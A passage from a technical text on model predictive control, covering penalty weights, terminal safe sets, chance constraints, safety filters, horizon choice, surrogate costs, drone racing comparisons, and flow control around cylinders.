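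With the penalty $w s$, the derivative is $2(x-1)+w$, so the best choice is $x=1-w/2$ for $w<2$ and exactly $x=0$ for $w\ge 2$.

| Weight $w$ | $x$ with penalty $w s^2$ | $x$ with penalty $w s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

Engineers call the linear penalty *exact* because, above a certain weight, it gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever some plan satisfies that constraint. When no plan does, the optimizer can still return a plan that violates it. The threshold weight is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the rest of the cost would fall if the limit were loosened. For the limit $x \le 0$, the cost $(x-1)^2$ falls by 2 per unit of $x$ at $x=0$, so the weight must be at least 2.

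The threshold depends on how much breaking the limit would improve the objective. If the target moves from $x=1$ to $x=3$, the threshold rises to 6, and a weight of 4, which was safe before, now gives $x=1$, which breaks the limit. The collision penalty failed for the same reason when someone moved the furniture. An exact penalty needs a weight well above the largest multiplier likely to occur while the robot is running, although very large weights can slow a gradient solver.

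The two penalties also differ in how they spread a violation over time. A linear penalty is the same for coming 10 cm too close for one step as for coming 1 cm too close for ten steps. A squared penalty is ten times as large in the first case. If a violation is unavoidable, most people would probably prefer the smaller, longer one, so some designers use both penalties.

### Making sure a permitted plan remains

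Slack helps once the controller has run out of permitted plans, but it is better to avoid running out. A controller is *recursively feasible* if, whenever a permitted plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, after the controller has applied the first action. Obeying the constraints at every predicted step doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a robot driving towards a wall predicts its path over less than its stopping distance, it can satisfy all the constraints until the wall comes within the predicted path, and by then it is too late to brake.

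The usual remedy is a condition on the last predicted state, $x_N$. After one step, the rest of the old plan still leads through permitted states to $x_N$, provided that the model is right and nothing in the surroundings has moved. The new prediction extends one step further, so the controller needs one more permitted action at the end. That action exists if $x_N$ lies in a *control-invariant* set $S$, which is a set of permitted states that the robot can always remain in:

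$$\text{for every } x\in S \text{ there is a permitted } u \text{ such that } f(x,u)\in S.$$

A set used this way is a *terminal safe set*. The simplest one contains the states in which the robot is at rest, since it can usually stay there. But if every plan has to end at rest, the robot moves slowly. Larger sets allow faster motion, but engineers can rarely compute them exactly for a nonlinear machine such as a robot arm. They can train a neural network to approximate one, but the approximation is generally not invariant, so the guarantee no longer holds.

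In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) compared these options on a simulated Unitree Z1 robot arm. The arm moved four joints to bring its hand to a target near a ball and the ground. The objective contained only the squared distance to the target and the effort, so obstacle avoidance depended entirely on the constraints. Each controller ran for four seconds from each of the same 400 random starting positions, replanning every 5 milliseconds. A run failed if a joint passed its limit or the hand hit an obstacle.

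Almost 70% of the runs failed with a horizon of 15 steps (75 milliseconds) and no condition on the final state. When every plan had to end at rest, none failed at any horizon. But the total cost of these runs was always more than 30% above the lowest the team could find by optimising the whole four seconds at once. The excess grew quickly as the horizon got shorter, because the arm had less time to speed up and stop again. Since the cost is mostly squared distance from the target, the higher cost means the hand spent longer away from it.

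The learned safe set recovered about half of that loss. A neural network trained on 600,000 examples estimates the highest speed, for a given pose and direction of motion, from which the arm can still stop within 45 steps without breaking a limit. The team reduced this speed by a safety margin to allow for the network's errors. The excess cost of the controllers using the set, with a horizon of 45 steps, rose from about 15% to about 18% as the margin increased.

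Lunardi and colleagues also stopped relying only on the last predicted state. If any predicted state lies in the safe set, the robot has a permitted way to reach it. Their *receding-constraint* controller therefore makes one predicted state in the set a hard constraint and moves that constraint one step closer to the present at each cycle. A linear penalty encourages the plan to end in the set, and whenever it does, the hard constraint can move later in the plan again. If the constraint gets too close to the present, the controller begins a stopping manoeuvre. With safety margins above 30%, this controller failed in less than 2% of the 400 runs.

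The figures on cost leave out every starting position from which any controller failed, so they cover the easier cases. The comparison of failures is also uneven, because only the three controllers the team was promoting could fall back on an earlier plan or abort safely. That may explain some of their advantage over an ordinary soft terminal constraint. But it doesn't affect the gap between 70% and zero, because neither of the controllers with those results had a fallback.

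The learned set was almost control invariant. The team tested 100,000 states near its edge, where errors were most likely, and 0.91% failed. Only 0.02% failed the weakest of the conditions that the new controllers require, which helps explain why they did better with an imperfect set. In further simulations, the arm's true masses and inertias differed from the model's, and the controllers failed more often as the difference grew. The team then had to add margins by hand, because the argument for recursive feasibility assumes an exact model.

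In a test on a real six-joint arm, the hand followed a box that a person deliberately moved towards obstacles, and the arm stayed within every limit. Because of friction in the joints, the controller started each new plan from its previous prediction instead of a measurement. The trial shows that the method can run on real hardware, but it didn't test the controller with feedback from the arm.

### Limits on things nobody can predict exactly

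The obstacles in those tests stood still. A person's future position is uncertain, and a robot in the same room often has no plan that excludes contact completely. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of breaking a limit instead:

$$\Pr(x_i\in\mathcal X)\ge 1-\delta .$$

If the error in a predicted distance is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, a limit on the risk that the true distance falls below $d_{\min}$ becomes an ordinary constraint with a margin. The predicted distance must be at least $d_{\min}+z\,\sigma_i$, where $z$ is 1.64 for a risk of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The designer has to state the acceptable risk explicitly, which a collision penalty doesn't require.

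The allowed risk is easy to misread because it usually applies to one step, not the whole plan. A 1% risk at each of 20 steps can add up to as much as 20% over the plan, or 18% if the errors are independent. To keep the whole plan below 1%, the designer can allow 0.05% per step, which raises $z$ to 3.29.

Valenti and Notarstefano (2026), in *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems*, use a margin of this kind for a small self-driving car that has to avoid another vehicle. The controller learns the other vehicle's behaviour while driving and predicts its path. It treats both vehicles as circles of radius $r$, whose centres must stay at least

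$$D_i=2r+n_\sigma\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_i}$$

apart. Here $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of the other vehicle's predicted position, the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up its variances in the two directions, and the designer picks $n_\sigma$ to set the level of confidence. With invented numbers of 15 cm for $r$ and 3 for $n_\sigma$, a spread of 2 cm at the first step requires 36 cm between the centres. A spread of 20 cm at the end of the prediction requires 90 cm.

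This controller makes the distance a hard constraint at the first predicted step and a soft one, with a squared penalty, at all later steps. If the constraint were hard at every step, an abrupt change in the other vehicle's predicted path could leave no permitted plan. As in the example with $x$, the squared penalty allows small violations whenever following the reference path would take the car inside the margin. Valenti and Notarstefano acknowledge this trade between temporary violations and tracking. It seems sensible, since the controller will revise the later steps before they happen and part of the margin is there only to allow for uncertainty. However, the hard constraint covers only the next 50 milliseconds in their simulations, so the car can satisfy it cycle after cycle and still reach a state from which no action satisfies it at the next step.

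### Safety filters

A *safety filter* outside the predictive controller can also provide protection. It changes any action the controller proposes that would take the system out of a set of safe states. An engineer can then retune the objective without changing the filter.

One common type uses a *control barrier function*, a function $B(x)$ that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter solves a small optimization problem of its own:

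$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_{\text{MPC}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot B(x,u)+\alpha B(x)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The condition allows $B$ to shrink, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. Take a robot that can set its speed $v$ directly and drives towards a wall at distance $d$. With $B=d$, the condition becomes $v\le\alpha d$. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the controller proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter changes nothing at 2 m from the wall, reduces the speed to 1 m/s at 1 m, and to 0.2 m/s at 20 cm. Real motors produce accelerations instead of speeds, which requires a nested version of the same condition.

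A *predictive safety filter* looks further ahead, checking before each proposed action that the robot will still have a permitted way back to a known safe set afterwards. Lunardi and colleagues describe a version that simulates the proposed action followed by a backup policy, such as braking. If the simulation reaches the safe set, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, it follows the backup policy for that step. This works even with a small safe set, but if the controller's objective ignores safety, the filter may trigger the backup so often that the robot makes little progress. Including the known hazards in the planning problem as well helps prevent this.

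*Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a barrier filter on a simulated arm with two 4 m links. The arm had to move its tip past stacked parts and cargo. The predictive controller's objective included distance to the target and effort, but nothing about the cargo. Without the filter, the controller drove the tip straight through the unsafe region.

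The team trained a small neural network on 5,792 labelled points to provide the barrier function. They penalized labelling an unsafe point safe more heavily than the reverse. With equal penalties, the network misclassified 77 unsafe points and 82 safe ones. At the setting the team chose, it missed no unsafe points but labelled 387 safe ones unsafe, about 9% of all the safe points. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%, so an engineer choosing by accuracy would have picked the more dangerous network. These counts come from the training points, so the network may still miss an unsafe place between them.

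During the run, the unsafe region suddenly grew on three occasions, and each time the team gave the network several dozen new labelled points. The tip reached its target without a collision. The team then removed one part of the method at a time. Without the updates, the filter worked until the region first grew, then let the tip collide. Without the unequal error costs, the learned region missed part of the real one, and the tip entered that part. In both cases the filter enforced its condition on a learned region that didn't match the real one.

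This was a simulation with correct labels supplied on time. On a real robot, sensors or people would have to detect the change, and the filter would then need time to learn it. Hu and colleagues' method updated its network in less than 10 milliseconds on average, while retraining a conventional neural network took about three seconds. At their control interval of 0.05 seconds, the arm would have moved for around 60 cycles with an outdated filter during that retraining.

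### Too much caution

A designer who widens every margin in response can end up with a robot that doesn't move. Suppose a person stands in the middle of a corridor 4 m wide, and the standard deviation of their predicted position grows by 0.3 m per second. Three seconds ahead, it is 0.9 m, and a 1% chance constraint adds a margin of 2.1 m on each side. The corridor has only 2 m on each side, so no path past the person satisfies the constraint, although a human would walk by.

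In a dense crowd, a planner can judge every way forward to be unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause called this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. They argued that predicting each person's motion separately wouldn't solve it, even with more accurate predictions. People in a crowd make room for one another, so the planner has to predict how they will respond to the robot. If it treats them as moving obstacles that ignore the robot, it won't find the gaps that would open as the robot approached.

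A robot that freezes fails at its task, and freezing isn't always safe. One that stops in a doorway may block someone's way out. People may also switch off a protective function that keeps stopping the machine.

Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, make the amount of caution adjustable. Their planner chooses the robot's actions as though the person will respond in the worst possible way for the robot's cost. If the person could do anything at any moment, a drone would have to keep moving away from them. The planner therefore considers only human action sequences $w$ that are close to a prediction $\hat w$:

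$$\lVert \hat w-w\rVert^2\le\lambda .$$

With $\lambda$ near zero, the robot plans as if its prediction were correct, while a large $\lambda$ makes it plan for almost any outcome. Christie and Losey varied $\lambda$ in simulations in which a robot crossed a plane among one to ten people. The robot predicted that they would walk straight to their goals, but they often deviated. With larger values of $\lambda$, the robot stayed farther from people and hit them less often when they deviated, but it took longer paths. The method gives no rule for choosing $\lambda$, and because it treats collisions as a cost, the designer must also choose their weight.

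A better prediction reduces the need for caution. In 1,089 further simulated trials, collisions were generally fewest when the planner's model of the person matched the person's behaviour. A pessimistic model, in which people follow the robot, made the robot avoid them more and reach its goal less reliably.

The method also did well in a test with 24 people, who walked around a room collecting Lego bricks for a tower while a small drone circled the room. Each person spent five minutes with the new planner and five with an older method that approximates the same worst-case problem. With the new planner, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, and participants felt safer. It also completed slightly more circuits, although that difference could be chance ($p=0.14$), so the drone was not safer merely because it did less. The study compared two planners, not two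 values of $\lambda$, so the evidence for the trade-off comes only from simulation.

### The objection that people write constraints too

The main objection to relying on constraints is that people write these too, and can get them wrong or leave something out. In Lunardi and colleagues' first task, for example, the collision check covered only a sphere around the hand, so a run in which the elbow hit the ball would have counted as a success. Their later tests checked the whole arm. Hu and colleagues' barrier function depends only on the position of the tip, so it doesn't prevent the arm's long links from sweeping through the cargo. Such simplifications are normal in research but would be dangerous on a factory floor.

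Optimization makes such mistakes worse because, when a constraint affects the plan, the best permitted answer usually lies exactly on the limit, as it did in the example with $x$. If someone draws a boundary 5 cm too far out and the shortest path runs along it, the controller will send the robot 5 cm too far out on every trip.

Defenders of constraints can reply that a limit is easier to get right than a weight. The right weight depends on everything else in the objective, whereas a minimum distance of half a metre means the same in every room, and anyone can measure whether the robot kept it. The designer can also choose to err on the side of caution, as Hu and colleagues did when they gave up 387 safe points to avoid missing an unsafe one.

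The reply is convincing for hazards that someone has identified and can measure, such as contact with a person or a joint exceeding its range. It works less well for a requirement like "without alarming anyone", which has no clear boundary and probably has to remain a cost. It also doesn't help with hazards nobody wrote a limit for, such as the vegetation in the off-road test.

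## Choosing how far ahead the controller looks

A controller with the right cost, the right limits and an accurate model can still crash if it adds up the cost over too short a future.

### Stopping in time

Take a vehicle that drives at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs $10^2/(2\times 5)=10$ m to stop, which takes 2 s. Suppose its controller predicts 0.8 s ahead. The vehicle covers at most 8 m in that time, so when a wall is 9 m away, no plan reaches it. Driving on has the lowest cost, although the vehicle can no longer stop in time. If it brakes fully from the moment the wall is 8 m away, it hits the wall at

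$$v=\sqrt{10^2-2\times 5\times 8}=\sqrt{20}\approx 4.5\text{ m/s}.$$

| Horizon (s) | Distance covered at 10 m/s (m) | Speed at the wall with full braking (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 7.7 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 |

The real impact would probably be harder. When the wall is just under 8 m away, light braking keeps the vehicle from reaching it for 0.8 s and loses less speed than full braking. If the controller always picks the gentlest steady braking that avoids the wall within its horizon, the vehicle doesn't brake fully until the wall is 5.9 m away, and hits it at 5.4 m/s. With this rule, the controller needs a horizon of about 1.3 s to stop the vehicle safely.

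A larger collision penalty doesn't help, because at 9 m no plan contains a collision to penalize. Once every plan ends in the wall, a fixed penalty can make things worse. It adds the same amount to every plan, so a term that penalizes lost speed favours the plans that don't brake.

Scoring a hand-written plan with the controller's own objective worked as a test for the cart, but it is misleading here. With the wall 10 m away, "brake now" scores better than driving on over 2 s but worse over 0.8 s, so the shorter test makes the objective look wrong. An engineer should therefore repeat the test with a longer horizon before changing any weights.

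The controller also needs a longer horizon at higher speeds. At 20 m/s the vehicle needs 40 m to stop, so a 1 s horizon, which is just long enough at 10 m/s, leads to an impact at 14 m/s.

Longer horizons take more computing time. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, measured how long a racing drone's controller took to compute each command. It took 13.5 ms with a horizon of two steps, 37.5 ms with five and 210 ms with fifty. The drone needed a command every 20 ms, so only the two-step version was fast enough. Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026), in *CA-AC-MPC*, have since made this type of controller much faster by running it on a graphics processor. In *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), a drone-racing planner that modelled how opponents would react beat ordinary MPC at moderate speeds, but the delay from its slow planning cancelled that advantage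 at higher speeds.

### How large a penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a similar example of a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but can't avoid doing so even by braking at once. The paper calls such a state *irrecoverable* and calculates how large the penalty for unsafe states must be for the best policy to avoid irrecoverable states too.

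They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that the reward per step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ below 1. From an irrecoverable state, a violation follows within $H^*$ steps whatever the controller does. After the violation, the system stays in the unsafe state and receives $-C$ at every step for ever. The penalty is then large enough if

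$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

The proof compares the best doomed plan with the worst safe one. A doomed plan earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ per step forever, while a safe plan earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. The formula ensures that the safe plan scores higher.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty $C$ must exceed 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10, 1.7 if it is 100, and 151 if it is 500. The required penalty also depends on the time step. The vehicle at 10 m/s can be in an irrecoverable state for almost 2 s before it hits the wall. With a time step of 0.1 s, that is 20 steps, and $C$ must exceed 0.22. With a time step of 0.01 s and the same $\gamma$, it is 200 steps, and $C$ must exceed 6.5.

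A predictive controller usually adds up $N$ steps without discounting. The same comparison then gives

$$C>\frac{H^*r_{\max}-N r_{\min}}{N-H^*}\qquad\text{for } N>H^*.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $H^*=20$, the penalty must exceed 1 for a horizon of 40 steps and 20 for a horizon of 21. At 20 steps or fewer, no penalty is large enough to guarantee safety, because a plan that leads to an unavoidable violation may collect its full reward within the horizon before the violation occurs.

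Thomas and colleagues' appendix sketches an extension to random dynamics, where $p$ is the risk at which an action becomes unacceptable and $q$ is the minimum chance that a violation then follows within $H$ steps. The comparison works only if $q\gamma^{H}$ is greater than $p$, but they note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so no penalty seems to work. This makes sense because an action just below the risk threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it, and a penalty can't reliably separate them.

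The team also tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots. A violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm learned a dynamics model, used it to predict ten steps ahead and set $C$ by the formula. It earned at least as much reward as several model-free safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. It still had some violations, which isn't surprising, because the guarantee requires a set of predictions that always includes the true next state and a policy that assumes the worst of them. The team used the average prediction instead because assuming the worst worked less well in practice.

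### What the terminal cost is for

The terminal cost $\Phi$ stands in for the second part of the total future cost:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\ell(x_i,u_i)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)+\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\ell(x_i,u_i).$$

If the controller acts optimally after step $N$, the second sum depends only on the state $x_N$. This minimum remaining cost is called the *value function*, and it is the ideal terminal cost. With the exact value function as its terminal cost, a controller would only need to look one step ahead.

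A good terminal cost for the vehicle is very large if the predicted final state leaves less than the $v_N^2/10$ metres it needs to stop before the wall, and zero otherwise. Suppose the wall is 10 m away. After 0.8 s of driving on, the vehicle is 2 m from the wall and needs 10 m to stop, so this plan incurs the penalty. After 0.8 s of full braking, it is 3.6 m from the wall at 6 m/s and needs exactly 3.6 m to stop, so this plan avoids the penalty. With the same short horizon, the controller therefore brakes in time, provided the sensors have detected the wall. A terminal safe set imposes the same condition as a hard constraint.

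Without a terminal cost, the objective leaves out everything that happens after the horizon. A plan can end at full speed in front of a wall without penalty, and the controller won't choose a plan that raises the cost now for a benefit that comes after the horizon. Suppose changing lanes to overtake a slow car adds 3 to the cost and then saves 0.5 per step. Over a 5-step horizon it saves only 2.5, so the controller stays behind the slow car. Over 15 steps it saves 7.5, so the controller overtakes.

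A terminal cost learned from data will contain errors. These change which plan the controller chooses only if they differ between final states. Suppose the learned estimate puts every stopping distance 20% too low, and the controller brakes as late as the estimate permits. It then starts braking 9.3 m from the wall and hits it at 2.7 m/s. With no prediction, using the estimate alone, it would start at 8 m and hit the wall at 4.5 m/s. A longer horizon makes the controller less dependent on the estimate. Romero and colleagues also point out that a controller's plans may pass through different states from those in the training data, which can degrade performance.

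### Giving the controller a different cost on purpose

Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, question whether the controller should minimize the true cost at all. A predictive controller has a short horizon, a solver that may stop at a local minimum and an approximate model. Its plans also ignore the fact that it will replan with better information. A plan with a low true cost therefore doesn't always lead to driving with a low true cost. They propose giving the controller a *surrogate cost*, with weights $\theta'$ chosen so that the resulting behaviour scores well on the true cost $C_\theta$:

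$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}C_\theta\big(x_t,\,u_t^{\text{MPC}}(\theta')\big)\right].$$

Here $u_t^{\text{MPC}}(\theta')$ is the action the controller takes when it plans with the surrogate, and $T$ is the length of the whole task. The average is over starting positions and other drivers' behaviour.

The team searched for the weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. It draws a group of candidate weight vectors from a normal distribution, simulates a drive with each, and moves the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest true cost. The search stopped after 85 candidates. The team compared the result with two baselines: the same controller using the true cost, and the best of 85 random weight vectors.

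All the tests used a driving simulator. The true cost was a weighted sum of terms for speed, collisions, leaving the road and position relative to the lanes. The controller looked 5 steps ahead, while the tasks lasted 15 or 20 steps.

| Situation | What the controller did with the true cost | What it did with the surrogate | Reduction in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow car is ahead | Slowed down and stayed behind it | Changed lanes | 86% |
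| Another car blocks the lane to the right | Stayed in the left lane | Slowed down, then moved right | 24% |
| A slow car straddles two lanes and will pick one | Slowed down and picked a lane at random | Kept its speed, then took the free lane | 49% |

The evolutionary search also did better than random search. When the team added a side wind that the planner's model left out, the surrogates worked about as well as without wind. But the search had scored the candidates in a simulator that included the wind, so an engineer would need either such a simulator or many real drives.

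For the first situation, Jain and colleagues also tried a learned terminal cost. It reduced the total by 60% when added to the true cost, and by 80% when the surrogate was used as well. They conclude that the two methods complement each other. Adding the surrogate did improve on the result with the terminal cost, but the surrogate on its own had achieved a reduction of 86%, so there is no sign that the terminal cost helped the surrogate.

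The 24% gain in the second situation also needs qualifying, because the solver had only one starting guess. The surrogate helped it escape a local minimum, whereas Tedrake would supply a better starting guess.

Choosing a cost for its effect predates this paper. For example, *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) works out which cost makes a predictive controller reproduce a control law the engineer already has.

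### Drone racing: a better optimiser or a better objective?

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared predictive control with reinforcement learning on a task with a clear goal, which was to fly through a series of gates in the shortest time.

One predictive controller tracked a time-optimal trajectory that took hours to compute beforehand. Its cost was the squared difference between the drone's state and the state planned for that moment. The other used contouring control, a method from *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021), which rewards progress along a path and penalizes distance from it, without a timetable. The learned controller, a neural network trained in simulation, had no path to follow. Its reward at each step was

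$$r_k=\lVert g_k-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g_k-p_k\rVert-0.01\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert,$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ the drone's position and $\omega_k$ its rate of rotation. A collision cost 10 and finishing the race earned 10.

| Test | Tracking | Contouring | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with the simple model used for design | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
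| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The predictive controllers flew slightly faster laps when their model was right, but usually crashed when it was wrong. The real drone failed as often as it did because it was flying at its limit. In earlier work with reduced thrust, the tracking method had completed every lap, in an average of 6.12 s.

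To find the reason for the difference, Song and colleagues trained a network on the tracking cost. The network tracked the trajectory less accurately than MPC, and both failed in the realistic simulator. Reinforcement learning was therefore no better than MPC at optimising that cost. They then trained one network on the tracking cost and another on gate progress, without varying the simulated drone during training. In the realistic simulator, only the network trained on gate progress passed through all the gates. They conclude that reinforcement learning outperformed MPC because it "optimizes a better objective".

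The two networks differed only in their objective, so the experiment shows that the objective matters. The team didn't test MPC with gate progress, so the results don't rule out that predictive control could use a better objective. They say that classic optimal control can't handle gate progress. A short horizon would also be a problem, because the drone would rush at the next gate without lining up for the one after it. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) notes that the computation required in flight limits MPC to relatively short horizons.

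The paper describes all three objectives, including gate progress, as proxies for minimum time. If the drone starts 10 m from a gate, the progress terms add up to 10 by the time it arrives, whether that takes one second or five. A faster drone scores higher only because later rewards count less, or because it passes more gates in the time available.

Later predictive controllers have closed most of the gap. Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *MPCC++*, kept the contouring objective but moved the gates from the cost into a hard constraint, a tunnel that narrows at each gate. They also added a terminal set, corrected the model with flight data and used an automatic search to tune the weights by lap time. They report lap times similar to those of the best learned controller, with no gate crashes. Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative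 Learning MPC*, then cut that controller's lap time by 6% on a real drone.

Romero and colleagues came closest to the missing test. Their controller solves an MPC problem with a two-step horizon, using a cost function supplied by a neural network trained on the gate-progress reward. On the real drone it averaged 5.40 s with 87.5% success, compared with 5.39 s and 85.7% for a network that controlled the drone directly. In a simulated gust with a force 1.5 times the drone's weight, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the direct network and 0% for a tracking MPC. It took 11.5 hours to train, compared with 21 minutes for the direct network. These results support Song and colleagues on the importance of the objective, and show that a predictive controller can benefit from the gate-progress reward too.

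Unequal tuning may explain part of the original gap. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found that studies comparing learned and classical quadrotor controllers often optimised only the learned one for the task. The difference in performance was much smaller when both had the same objective, data and information about the path ahead. They tested how well a simpler kind of classical controller followed curves, so their result doesn't directly refute the racing comparison. But experts hand-tuned the contouring controller in that comparison, which is the sort of practice they criticise.

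Opinion still favours learning for driving at the limit of a vehicle's grip, and *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls it the strongest demonstrated approach for racing and drifting. The paper also describes a record-setting policy in a car-racing game as optimising the contouring objective directly, without a planner. If so, its objective was much the same as in predictive control, and its advantage came from something else, perhaps the longer horizon. Song and colleagues' drone beat three professional human pilots, but it had the help of 36 motion-capture cameras. In *On Your Own* (2025), where the drone had no external sensing, the best human lap was faster, at 5.04 s to the drone's 5.60 s.

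### When the cost no longer states the task

The vehicle with the 0.8 s horizon shows how a surrogate can go wrong. An engineer could lower the target speed in its cost from 10 to 8 m/s. The vehicle would then need 6.4 m to stop, which is the distance it covers in 0.8 s, so it could stop in time if it braked fully as soon as the wall came within range. But the engineer would have chosen 8 m/s only because it suits these brakes and this horizon. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle hits the wall at 3.6 m/s. If a faster computer extends the horizon to 2 s, the vehicle still drives at the lower speed even though it no longer needs to, and whoever reads the cost may assume that someone prefers that speed.

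Jain and colleagues' surrogates have the same weakness. The one for overtaking penalizes the car for staying in the centre of its lane, which helps when a slow car is ahead but would presumably make it wander on an empty road. The one for moving right works partly by lowering the collision penalty. This surrogate reduced the true cost in that situation, but a safety reviewer who read its weights would conclude that the designers cared less about collisions than they did. Inverse reward design, which uses the weights as evidence of what the designers wanted, would produce the same error.

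The team tested the surrogates on 24 new starting positions and speeds. In the first two situations, a surrogate tuned on a single start beat the true cost. For the car straddling two lanes, surrogates tuned on fewer than five starts often did worse than the true cost, and only those tuned on more than five consistently did better. The new starts were variations on the original ones, so even the good results are little evidence of how the surrogates would perform on a different road. The team also used a separate surrogate for each situation and left finding one that works across many tasks to future work.

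Romero and colleagues' controller has no fixed weights to review, because its network produces new ones for every command. They found that, in a simple hovering task, the learned cost closely matched the shape of the value function, so it probably filled much of the role of a terminal cost. That is reassuring for hovering, but a reviewer can't use it to predict what the controller will sacrifice for speed near a gate.

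A surrogate is easier to defend when the designer writes down the true cost and keeps scoring the machine's behaviour with it, especially after changing the horizon, solver or vehicle. Making collisions a hard constraint, as Krinner and colleagues did with the gates, also helps by keeping collisions out of the search. Neither measure protects against a mistake in the true cost. The search scores 85 candidates against that cost, and if the cost omits something that matters, the winner may be the candidate that benefits most from the omission.

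## Choosing what to measure when the system is a fluid

To search for a good surrogate, engineers need a true cost to score the candidates with. For a driving robot, they can usually write one down and compute it from a log. This is much harder for air flowing round a lorry or water round the legs of an oil platform. People care about the fuel burnt in a year or the metal fatigue that builds up over a decade, but the controller has only a few measured forces, pressures or velocities, and can predict them for only a short time.

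### A cylinder in a stream

Much of the research on flow control uses a circular cylinder in a steady stream, because it is a simple shape with a complicated wake. The flow depends mainly on the *Reynolds number*,

$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{UD}{\nu},$$

where $U$ is the speed of the stream, $D$ the cylinder's diameter and $\nu$ the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. The number compares the fluid's inertia with the friction inside it. Below about 47, the wake is steady. Above that, vortices break away from the two sides of the cylinder in turn, which engineers call *vortex shedding*, and each one pushes the cylinder sideways. A cylinder typically sheds a pair of vortices in the time the stream takes to travel about five diameters. A chimney 5 m across in a 10 m/s wind is therefore pushed from side to side every 2.5 s.

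The force along the stream is the *drag* $F_d$, and the force across it is the *lift* $F_l$, even when it points sideways. Researchers scale both to make different cylinders comparable:

$$C_d=\frac{2F_d}{\rho U^2D},\qquad C_l=\frac{2F_l}{\rho U^2D},$$

where $\rho$ is the fluid's density and the forces are per metre of cylinder.

A controller can change the flow by spinning the cylinder or by blowing and sucking fluid through small openings. If the cylinder spins steadily, one side moves with the stream and the other against it. The wake bends, and the fluid pushes the cylinder sideways, as air curves the path of a spinning ball.

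The controllers with learned models described below all worked in two-dimensional simulations at Reynolds numbers between 50 and 200. A wire 1 mm thick in a draught of 1.5 m/s has a Reynolds number of 100, while a car 1.5 m high moving at 30 m/s has a Reynolds number of about three million. The simulation results are therefore better evidence about how to write an objective than about how much fuel a car could save.

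### From fuel to a score

The power needed to overcome drag is $F_d\,U$, so lower drag at the same speed means less fuel if nothing else changes. But the controller might use power itself or create a side force that the vehicle has to correct, and a score that contains only drag leaves out both.

The period over which the controller averages also matters. If the lift rises and falls as a sine wave, its average is zero over a whole cycle but 64% of the peak over half a cycle. A controller that looks half a cycle ahead and penalizes average lift will therefore act against a steady side force that doesn't exist.

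The objective can contain only quantities that the model predicts. If the model predicts only the forces on one cylinder, the controller can't account for what the wake will do to a second cylinder downstream, even if the second cylinder is the one that vibrates. But the engineer can change the objective without retraining the model, as long as the model already predicts everything in the new one. By contrast, a network trained by reinforcement learning usually needs more training when its reward changes.

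### Calming a turbulent channel

The most ambitious early test of predictive control on a fluid had few of these limitations, because the controller had complete information about the flow. In *DNS-based predictive control of turbulence*, Bewley, Moin and Temam (2001) simulated turbulent flow between two parallel walls. The controller blew fluid in and sucked it out through the walls, in equal amounts, to reduce the turbulence and the drag. The flow was computed by direct numerical simulation (DNS), which solves the equations of fluid motion without a simplified model of the turbulence. The controller used the same equations for prediction, so its model was essentially exact.

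In some cases the turbulence died out, leaving the flow *laminar* (smooth), and drag fell by more than 50%. This was far better than earlier methods using the same kind of blowing and suction. Those methods included neural networks and *opposition control*, a simple rule for countering the motion of fluid towards or away from the wall.

The controller had to plan far enough ahead to achieve this. The flow became laminar only with a horizon of at least about 25 *wall units* of time. One wall unit is

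$$t_w=\frac{\nu}{u_\tau^2},\qquad u_\tau=\sqrt{\tau_w/\rho},$$

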